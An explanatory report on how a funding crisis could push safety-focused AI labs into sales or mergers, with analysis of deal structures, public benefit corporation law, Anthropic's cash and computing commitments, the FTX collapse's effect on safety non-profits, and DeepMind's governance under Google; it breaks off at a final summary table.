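# What happens to safety-focused AI labs and safety teams when a crisis forces mergers

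## The question, the companies and the terms

Safety-focused labs are AI developers and research groups that give reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason for existing. Training a leading model costs a great deal, and these labs depend on investors, lenders, donors and customers for the money. If the money ran out, a lab might close, be bought by a larger company, or carry on alone with fewer people. These labs employ safety teams, whose assigned work is to find, measure or reduce harms from the company's systems. A new owner could retain the safety team, keep its members but ignore their advice, or dismiss them.

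The trigger would be a shock, meaning a sudden loss of funding or revenue that a company cannot cover with ordinary borrowing or share sales. A distressed sale is one a company makes because it cannot pay its debts or fund its operations. No shock has yet pushed a large safety-focused lab into a distressed sale, so the evidence on what one would do is indirect. Anthropic, one of the largest such labs, looks a long way from that. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

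### The organisations

Anthropic develops the Claude models and has built its reputation on promising to put safe development ahead of commercial success. It listed its shares in November 2026 and has about 5,300 employees, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' financial interests.

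OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Since October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation under a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Former employees have criticised its move away from the original structure, and people disagree about whether it still counts as safety-focused.

Google DeepMind grew out of DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. It has spent longer inside a parent company than any other large lab.

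Safe Superintelligence, run by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is much smaller. Its only stated goal since its founding in 2024 has been to build a safe AI system far more capable than people, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, when its first product was still a subject of speculation in Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

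Besides the companies, there are non-profit research and testing groups such as METR, which measures what AI models can do. These groups have no shares to sell and depend largely on donations. A shock could still hurt them, because some of the donors' wealth is in AI companies. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports, for instance, that Anthropic's founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth. A collapse in Anthropic's share price would shrink that gift.

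### How a larger company can absorb a lab

Absorption means that a lab's people, assets or control pass to a larger company, by any legal route. The effects on staff, directors and creditors depend on the route.

| Route | Employment contracts | Board | Debts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share purchase | Continue with the lab as employer | Buyer can replace it if the shares carry enough votes | Stay with the lab, which the buyer now owns |
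| Asset purchase | In the US, staff need a new offer from the buyer | Seller's board stays, with little left to run | Mostly stay with the seller |
| Merger | Pass to the surviving company | The lab's board ends unless the lab is the survivor | Pass to the surviving company |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Chosen staff resign and sign new contracts | Stays with the start-up | Stay with the start-up |
| Control by a lender or large investor | Continue with the lab as employer | Lender or investor names some or most directors | Stay with the lab, or turn into shares |

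In a share purchase only the owners change, so staff keep their existing contracts. Those contracts give little protection once the buyer controls the board, because most American employers can dismiss people at will. But buying the shares does not always bring control of the board. At Anthropic, a trust holds a special class of share that elects a majority of the directors, and someone who bought up the ordinary shares would not get those seats, at least at first.

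In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses which parts of the company to take. It might want the trained models, the chips and the customer contracts, but not the team that tests models for dangers. In Britain, employees generally move to the buyer by law, on their existing terms, when a business is transferred as a going concern, which would matter for a London lab. Debts stay with the seller unless the buyer agrees to take them or a court applies successor liability, the rules that determine when a buyer takes on the seller's legal duties.

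In a merger, two companies become one. Many American companies, including Anthropic, fall under Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations* (2025), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, ends the merged company's separate existence and passes its debts, liabilities and duties to the survivor, while creditors keep their rights and their claims on particular property. Buyers often merge the target with an empty subsidiary so that the target itself survives, and the result then looks much like a share purchase. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a non-profit corporation without shares cannot merge with a PBC, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could merge with a Delaware testing group organised that way. That rule would not stop them from hiring the group's staff.

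In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company recruits a start-up's people and licenses its technology without buying the company. In its deal with the chip start-up Groq, for example, Nvidia licensed the technology without exclusive rights and recruited the founder along with other executives. As The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* explains, companies must report a merger to regulators, who can block it, while a licence followed by some hiring looks like ordinary business. Senator Warren's office (2026) groups Meta's deal with the data company Scale AI with these deals, although there Meta hired the chief executive and took a large minority stake. The start-up survives, sometimes as little more than a shell. In June 2024 the founders of Adept, an AI start-up, left for Amazon with about 66% of its employees, according to American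 Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. This may be the most tempting route for a lab short of money, because the licence fee can pay off investors while the larger company picks the people it wants. The remaining employees stay at a company that has lost its leaders.

Control can also change hands without a sale, as it did at MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC that lends to international students and is not an AI company. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) is a law firm's account of the case. MPower tried to raise money from new investors in late 2024 and failed, while its existing loans required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025. Two lenders, which already held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its ordinary shares, agreed to lend $28.125 million more. In return,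 they gained the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board. They also gained a veto over new shares, mergers, changes to the charter, any bankruptcy filing and the hiring and firing of managers. They could convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, which would have raised their stake from about 25% to about 85%. No employee's contract changed. A safety-focused lab that accepted similar terms would keep its name and staff, but new people would decide what the staff worked on.

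### Public benefit corporations, mission guardians and safety frameworks

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's founding document. Anthropic describes its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

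The duty is real but hard to enforce. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no direct duty to the public that is supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, listing would cut the required holding from $20 billion to $2 million. Even then, a director is safe if the decision was informed and disinterested and a sensible person could approve it. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders.

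PBC status makes its clearest difference when someone offers to buy the company. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must normally seek the best price reasonably available, a rule called *Revlon* after the case that established it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held in the MPower case that this rule does not bind the directors of a PBC. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, reads the decision to mean that these directors must balance all three interests when they approve a change of control.

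On this reading, a safety-focused lab could turn down the highest bidder for one with a better safety record. It could also accept a poor rescue offer, and its shareholders would struggle to object. But the ruling protects the mission less than it seems to. Cooley points out that the plaintiffs attacked only the MPower directors' search for a better price, so the directors won without anyone having to prove that they had weighed the public benefit.

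A company can also give up its PBC status, and since 2020 Delaware has not required a supermajority of shareholders to approve a conversion into or out of it. Anthropic has written that the form lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it, and gives this as the reason for adding a mission guardian. A mission guardian is a person or body with no financial stake that can overrule investors to protect a company's stated purpose. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the seven directors. The OpenAI Foundation has wider formal powers, since it appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI's business. It fits the definition less well, however, because it owns a large block of the company's shares and, in April 2026, all but one of its board members also sat on the board they were meant to oversee.

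A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. For example, it might commit the company to withhold a model from general release if tests show that the model can break into well-defended computer systems. New management can usually rewrite this policy, whereas a PBC's public purpose is in its charter, which takes a shareholder vote to change.

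### Four outcomes and their signs

A change of ownership can affect a lab's safety staff, their authority, their publications and the company's safety commitments. Tracking each one requires a sign that outsiders can observe.

Headcount is the indicator for staff. It must count the people doing safety work, because a company's total headcount doesn't show how many there are. After a licence-and-hire deal, it must also include those who moved to the new employer. A count taken only at Adept would have shown a collapse, whatever its former staff went on to do at Amazon.

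Authority is a safety team's power to delay, change or stop a training run or a release, rather than only advise on it. The evidence for it is a written rule that grants the power or a recorded case where someone used it. Such records are rare and hard to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model after tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped delay the release by several months. This is good evidence that the company's leaders were cautious, but it does not show whether the safety team could have stopped the release over the founders' objection. Gadinis added that Anthropic had felt ahead of its competitors at the time, and a lab in financial trouble would not have that reassurance.

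Papers are the easiest sign to count, but those published six months after a takeover probably report work that began before it, so a cut may take a year or more to show. A commitment is still in force if the company keeps running the evaluations it promised and holding back models that fail them, not merely if the policy remains on its website.

### The need for a comparison

If a safety team shrinks by half in the year after a takeover, the new owner may not be the cause. Safety teams also shrink at companies that haven't been bought, as OpenAI's did when around half of its safety researchers left during 2024. Companies in financial trouble also cut staff, whether or not they find a buyer.

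Some invented figures show how large the error could be. A lab with 100 safety staff runs out of money and finds a buyer, and 40 of them remain a year later. A similar lab, equally short of money, finds no buyer and falls from 100 to 55. A well-funded rival falls from 100 to 85 over the same period. A before-and-after count at the acquired lab would attribute all 60 losses to the takeover. Comparing the three labs would attribute only 15 to the sale, because 15 would have happened anyway and lack of money explains another 30.

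The subtraction works only if the labs were similar to begin with, and buyers do not choose at random. A buyer that wants strong researchers will pick a lab that has them and then try to keep them, which makes takeovers look less harmful than they are. Some troubled labs close, and compared with those, the lab that kept 40 people did well. After a shock, the fair comparison is with other labs in the same trouble, because carrying on as before is no longer possible.

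This requires several kinds of evidence. Company accounts can show which labs could run out of money, but not how a buyer would behave. Past takeovers, including those involving DeepMind, Twitter, xAI and Inflection, do show how buyers behave, but mostly under conditions unlike a general shortage of money. In November 2023, OpenAI came close to losing most of its staff to Microsoft within a few days. That episode is useful for seeing what employees do under threat, but much less useful for seeing what an owner does afterwards.

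Reorganisations at companies that kept their owners provide a baseline for judging the effects of mergers. Publication counts allow many labs to be compared over many years, but they don't measure safety teams' authority. Statistical studies of mergers in other industries have the large samples and comparison groups that AI lacks, though safety research, which may earn its owner nothing directly, may not fare like research that leads to products. Studies of earlier financial crises can show what companies do when money is short with research that may take many years to produce results, if it ever does. Legal texts establish what a buyer must keep, and the buyer decides whether to keep anything more.

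## Company accounts: who could be forced to sell

A lab's risk of a distressed sale depends on its cash, income and unavoidable bills. Among the large safety-focused developers, only Anthropic has published accounts detailed enough to show all three. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share listing, and Google pays Google DeepMind's bills. Smaller labs and non-profits mostly announce how much they have raised but not how fast they spend it.

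### Anthropic's cash and revenue

Anthropic published its S-1 prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, and in June it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026). In its November share offering, it sold 956 million shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. It also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Together these sales come to about $105 billion before fees.

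The share price has swung widely since then. It reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, 19 November, fell to $73.85 six days later, and hit a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The record price valued the company at about $1.63 trillion. A fall in the price doesn't reduce the money Anthropic has already raised, but it makes the next share sale harder. Before the IPO, prospective buyers' valuations had fallen from as much as $2 trillion in early October to as little as $1.1 trillion a month later, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

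Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity bought on short contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly on convertible notes. These are debts that can turn into shares, and their value rose with the company's.

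*Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (News, 2026) reports that no single customer provides more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue and that the five largest provide about a quarter. Its sales channels are more concentrated, with 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026 coming through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Losing one of these resellers would probably hurt Anthropic more than losing any one customer.

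Lenders still see some risk, mainly because of how much Anthropic has agreed to spend. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic has signed contracts for chips and data centres many years ahead. Press estimates of the total range from $417 billion to $895 billion, largely because they include different contracts.

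The figure of $518 billion in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. It covers six partners:

- $111.1 billion for Google
- $110 billion for Amazon
- $31.4 billion for Microsoft
- about $161.2 billion in equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom
- up to $84.5 billion for capacity from Elon Musk's xAI
- about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD

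Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80% of this total or must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. The first four items add up to almost exactly that share. Anthropic can cancel most of the xAI deal with 90 days' notice.

The lower figure of $417 billion, from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), covers agreements that begin in 2026 and 2027. Capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 raises the total to between $542 billion and $567 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion combines firm commitments with spending that might not happen.

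The company disclosed its own total of $895.4 billion for purchases and leases through 2045 in the November amendment. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

The timing of these payments matters more than the total for judging the risk of a forced sale. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, according to The Tribune. Using less capacity might not reduce the bill. For example, if Anthropic spends less with Amazon than it promised, it must pay the difference.

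### If revenue stalls or halves

The table below is an illustration of how long Anthropic's money would last if its growth stopped. The assumptions are simple:

- Anthropic starts in October 2026 with $237 billion: its June cash and investments plus the $105 billion from selling shares. It raises nothing more.
- Revenue either stays at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year or immediately falls to half that.
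- Costs other than computing stay at $18 billion a year. This is third-quarter revenue minus computing costs and adjusted operating income, multiplied by four.
- Anthropic pays its commitments on schedule and buys no other computing. After the first year, the payments due by the end of 2030 average $116 billion a year.

| Billions of dollars a year | Revenue stays flat | Revenue halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
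| Revenue | 68 | 34 |
| Costs other than computing | 18 | 18 |
| Commitments, first year | 70 | 70 |
| Shortfall, first year | 20 | 54 |
| Commitments, later years | 116 | 116 |
| Shortfall, later years | 66 | 100 |
| Cash runs out | Around the end of 2030 | Mid-2029 |

The example is too harsh because Anthropic could cancel the xAI contracts. If the total includes their full $84.5 billion, cancelling them would give Anthropic up to ten more months in the case where revenue halves. But the example is too generous in assuming that Anthropic could stop buying short-term computing at once. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reaches a similar yearly bill by another method. It estimates that the five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity.

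If its revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would have about four years to find customers, renegotiate contracts or sell more shares. This suggests it would carry on alone, perhaps with fewer people. Its computing contracts are mostly fixed, so salaries are among the few large costs it could cut quickly, and safety staff could lose their jobs even without a change of owner.

If revenue halved, Anthropic could not cover the $100 billion shortfall by cutting staff, because eliminating every cost other than computing would save only $18 billion a year. It would need its suppliers to accept less money, and they could ask for influence over the company in return. This resembles the position of MPower, the student lender whose creditors took control of its board, so the first outcome to expect is control by a lender or large investor.

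Anthropic has some protection against a takeover by a supplier. Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12% and carries no votes or board seat, Mint reports, and the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes. A supplier would need the founders' agreement to take control, which they might give if the alternative were bankruptcy.

Some of Anthropic's funding would also become more expensive just when the company needed it. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which relays reporting by Fortune. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13%, and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price. $42 billion of notes would then buy shares worth about $49 billion. Those shares would be about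 3% of the company at its December value, but about a quarter if its value had fallen to $150 billion.

An asset purchase is also possible. Under a separate deal, a new company will borrow $63 billion to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders might have to sell the equipment. Broadcom has promised to pay the difference if the sale raises less than 72.5% of the debt still outstanding. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $23.5 billion. This gives Broadcom a strong reason to help Anthropic stay in business.

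It might be hard to find another user for the chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA warned that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer companies use them. Google would be an obvious candidate to take them, and it could also hire the researchers it wanted without having to take on the safety team.

OpenAI may have similar problems, but its accounts are not public. It told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a source cited by The Paypers. Revenue alone is not enough to judge how long the company would survive a slump.

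### Labs with little or no revenue

Safe Superintelligence depends on money from investors, so a fall in sales would barely affect it. How long the $7 billion it has raised will last depends on how much computing it buys. If investors refused to provide more and the company had to sell, it would have few customers or contracts to offer a buyer, and its most valuable asset would be its researchers.

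That makes a licence-and-hire deal the most likely route. Meta's 2025 approach to Safe Superintelligence is a partial example, though it happened without a financial crisis. Meta tried to buy the company and, when that failed, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, is in a similar position, although safety is less central to its purpose. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025, before it had released a product. In January 2026, two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. A small lab can lose leaders to a larger company even when it has plenty of money, and running short would make it harder to keep the rest.

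### Non-profits and the collapse of FTX

Non-profit safety groups work with much smaller sums. In 2024, METR announced about $17 million in funding through the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every four hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Many of these groups also rely on the same few donors. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founding engineer of Skype. If one of these donors stopped giving, several groups could lose funding at once.

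The one real financial shock to hit AI safety research so far came in November 2022, when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed. Its charitable arm had launched the Future Fund that February to support work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. By September the fund had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

In early November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. The exchange could not pay them, because billions of dollars of their deposits had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

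Some groups lost promised grants that they had already planned to spend. Others had received their grants, but a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover payments made before the collapse. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as an evaluation team, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. FTX's administrators later sought records from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, about $6.5 million it had received in 2022.

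Open Philanthropy invited groups that had lost FTX funding to apply for help. The Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety both survived, and no larger company absorbed either. A non-profit that runs out of money is more likely to shrink, close or lose its staff to other employers than to find a buyer.

FTX's collapse left groups waiting for grants short of money, but Anthropic had already received its funding. FTX and its affiliates had invested about $500 million in the company earlier in 2022. The bankruptcy put their shares in the hands of administrators whose job was to repay creditors, and they sold the stake in 2024.

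### Which organisations would be hit first

thezvi stresses how little of its money Anthropic has spent and considers the company profitable for most practical purposes. On this view, a shock would spare the cash-rich labs and hit small groups first. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) emphasises how much Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't need the capacity, which suggests that the largest labs could be fragile too.

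The disagreement is partly about how long a slump would last. In the worked example, Anthropic can pay its bills for more than two and a half years even after losing half its revenue, while a small non-profit could be in trouble within months of losing its main donor. The first view is therefore more convincing for a short shock. The second becomes stronger if revenue stays low until 2028 or 2029, when yearly bills are much larger and investors may be unwilling to provide more money.

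The small groups are also exposed to Anthropic's share price, and not only through its founders' pledges. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors, and Anthropic's employees have promised shares to charity too. A donor who had set aside one million shares would have had $122 million to give at the December peak, but $74 million at the November low. A crash in AI shares could hurt non-profits long before Anthropic had to consider a sale. In 2022 Open Philanthropy could step in because its money did not come from FTX. After a crash in AI shares, the donors best placed to help might have lost much of their own wealth.

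## DeepMind inside Google, 2014 to 2026

DeepMind's history since Google bought it in January 2014 is the best long-term evidence of how a buyer treats a lab with stated safety aims.

Google did not rescue DeepMind from financial trouble. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, competed to buy it, and Google won with $650 million, according to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* in The Spectator. *DeepMind and Google*, in the magazine 1843, gives a price of $600 million and a return of about 5,000% for early investors.

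Several rich companies wanted to buy DeepMind, which let its founders ask for conditions. A lab about to run out of money would have much less bargaining power. It could not count on the same treatment even if Google had kept every promise, and it should probably expect worse if Google let promises lapse. DeepMind was also only about four years old when Google bought it and had no large safety team, so its history is better evidence of how safety work grows under a parent company than of what a buyer does with an established team.

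### The conditions of the sale

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, reportedly obtained two main conditions. Google would set up an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology, and nobody would use that technology for military purposes. Neither company has published the contract, so the exact wording is unknown. A separate Ethics and Safety Review Agreement reportedly gave the board control over any artificial general intelligence (a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do) that DeepMind built. The Spectator reports that DeepMind also kept its London headquarters and that Hassabis could pursue more or less whatever research he liked.

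The ethics board seems to have done very little. Google and DeepMind declined to say who sat on it. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has written that the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and that the company then effectively abandoned it. His timeline appears in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a July 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum that strongly criticizes Google.

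The meeting took place at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there and then helped start OpenAI as a competitor. *Book review*, also on LessWrong, quotes a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* saying that Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. On this account, Google was not solely to blame for the board's failure. Any lab choosing a mission guardian faces the problem that an outsider who understands the lab well enough to oversee it may also be able to compete with it.

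DeepMind's health business had a more active overseer. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid outsiders to review its work with British hospitals, which involved patients' medical records. The panel criticised the company in its annual reports. In November 2018 Google announced that it would move the health team into its own health division, and the panel came to an end. DeepMind said that a panel designed for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global one. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists the panel among a series of failed attempts to govern AI companies. Moving the work left the panel with nothing to review, so Google did not have to overrule it or dismiss its members for their criticism.

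### The attempt to leave

For several years, DeepMind's leaders sought stronger protection than a board inside Google. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says they proposed a partial spin-out and also a legal structure that non-profit groups use. They reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

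In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. He also said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, Fudzilla (2021) reports. Two of its members had DeepMind connections: Suleyman, who had by then moved to Google, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer. But this board could not act as a mission guardian, because its members worked for the company they would have to overrule and their pay depended on its success.

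The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale. Afterwards, Google owned the shares and paid the bills, and the founders could threaten little except to leave and take researchers with them. Google had little reason to give away a lab it had funded for seven years.

According to Kirsch, Hassabis then decided to put the energy that had gone into "trustless negotiation" into building trust with Google's leaders instead. Kirsch quotes him as saying, "Safety isn't about governance structures." This approach depended on DeepMind's leaders having influence inside Google, and for a few years they gained a lot of it.

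### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that combining the teams with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023). Hassabis presented the change in a note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, as a way to develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly".

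Google put Hassabis in charge of developing its most capable general AI systems. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and reported to Pichai. The merger ended DeepMind as a separate research lab but gave its leaders control of Google's most important models. Safety researchers there could now study the systems Google was about to release, but any delay they asked for would hold up Google's main products.

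Google moved more responsibility work into the lab a year later. Google's *Building for our AI future*, published in April 2024, announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Earlier that year Google had split up another responsibility team, about 30 people who reviewed its AI projects, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. About 90% of them moved to trust and safety, a global affairs group that fights abuse of Google's services, and nobody appears to have lost their job.

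The Responsibility and Safety Council is the lab's main reviewing body. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes it as a longstanding internal group that evaluates research, projects and collaborations. Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chair it. Because both are executives of the lab, the council is not independent of the company, though it can contribute expertise to decisions.

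### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

The limit on military use lasted longer than the ethics board. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published company-wide AI principles. It promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind also signed a public pledge that year not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

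Selling AI through Google's cloud business made the limit harder to maintain. In May 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025 Google replaced the weapons and surveillance exclusions in its principles with a general commitment to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments sharing their values should cooperate on national security.

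Google signed a new Pentagon contract in 2026. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent it. More than 250 of the lab's employees signed his petition asking Dean to fight the deal, and more than 600 employees signed an open letter against it. Turner also took Hassabis a proposal for a body to review military uses. Hassabis told him to send it to two senior policy staff, who Turner says did nothing with it before Google signed. Turner then resigned. In his view, the contract does not restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

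Hassabis maintains that "nothing's changed about our principles", which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 post that removed an explicit ban. It is less clear who decided on the contract. According to the LessWrong essay, Pichai may have overruled Hassabis. If he did, the influence that was supposed to replace formal protection failed on an issue DeepMind's founders had cared about since 2014.

### The August 2026 reorganisation

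Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in early August 2026 and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the move as a chance for Hassabis to concentrate on the future of AI and science. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked at DeepMind for 13 years, took over and reports to Pichai. Dean left to start a public benefit corporation with Google as a founding investor. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) links the changes to Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

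Control also moved away from London. In April Hassabis was still defending the city as a base, saying the people making AI "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S." (Fortune, 2026). Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters in California the year before. Insider.gr's *Google*, relaying a Financial Times report, describes the August changes as a shift from a culture of scientific research towards a business built on AI products.

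About three weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September.

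Team members feared they would lose independence and see less of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main model family, were doing. Without that access, they might not know which dangers to investigate. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the lab, and Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) adds that staff took their objections to managers.

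Google denied that the move would harm its safety work. It said many teams across the company work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This argument has some merit, because Google's trust and safety staff already worked in global affairs. But in 2024 Google had given almost the opposite reason for moving responsibility staff into DeepMind, saying it would put them near the people building the models.

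All these accounts of the staff's objections depend on the Journal, which had seen an internal email and message-board discussions. They are good evidence that the team was worried, but the harm it predicted had not yet happened. A better test would be whether the team still gets each new model early enough to examine it properly, and whether a bad result can delay the release. The refused transfers are more worrying than the team's new place on the organisation chart, because they suggest Google wanted the whole team to move and was willing to override the researchers' judgement of where they could work best.

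### What Google paid for

Google's money let DeepMind do expensive research for years without selling much to anyone. DeepMind's UK accounts record losses of £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. In 2019 its parent also waived about £1.1 billion in loans and interest, nearly three times the roughly £400 million Google had paid for the company.

DeepMind reported its first profit, of £44 million, in 2020, when its revenue tripled to £826 million. That revenue came from work for other Alphabet companies, so the profit mostly reflects how much Alphabet chose to pay DeepMind.

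OpenAI, which had no rich parent company, raised roughly $130 million in donations as a non-profit, less than a quarter of what DeepMind lost in 2018 alone. By 2019 it had decided that donations could not pay for the computing it needed, so it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

The accounts do not separate safety research from the rest of DeepMind's work, and the figures for safety staff are patchy:

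- In October 2017 DeepMind's new ethics unit had eight employees and planned to have about 25 within a year.
- In August 2024 the leaders of its AGI safety and alignment team said that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year.
- In August 2026 the responsibility team had about 90 people.

These figures cover different teams, so they do not form a single series. The team in the second item did almost double in about 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90), although some of that growth may have come from the merger with Google Brain rather than from hiring.

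The research also broadened. An older page, DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, lists three areas of technical safety work: specification (giving a system the right goals), robustness (keeping it reliable in unfamiliar conditions) and assurance (monitoring and controlling what it does). By June 2026 the lab's ethicists were spending more of their time on AI's long-term effects on jobs, the economy and politics. Arab48's *مع احتدام السباق العالمي* (2026), which summarises a Guardian profile of the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel, also reports that competition after ChatGPT had sped up product development and raised doubts about whether the ethics teams could keep pace.

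### The four outcomes

| Outcome | Result by September 2026 | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
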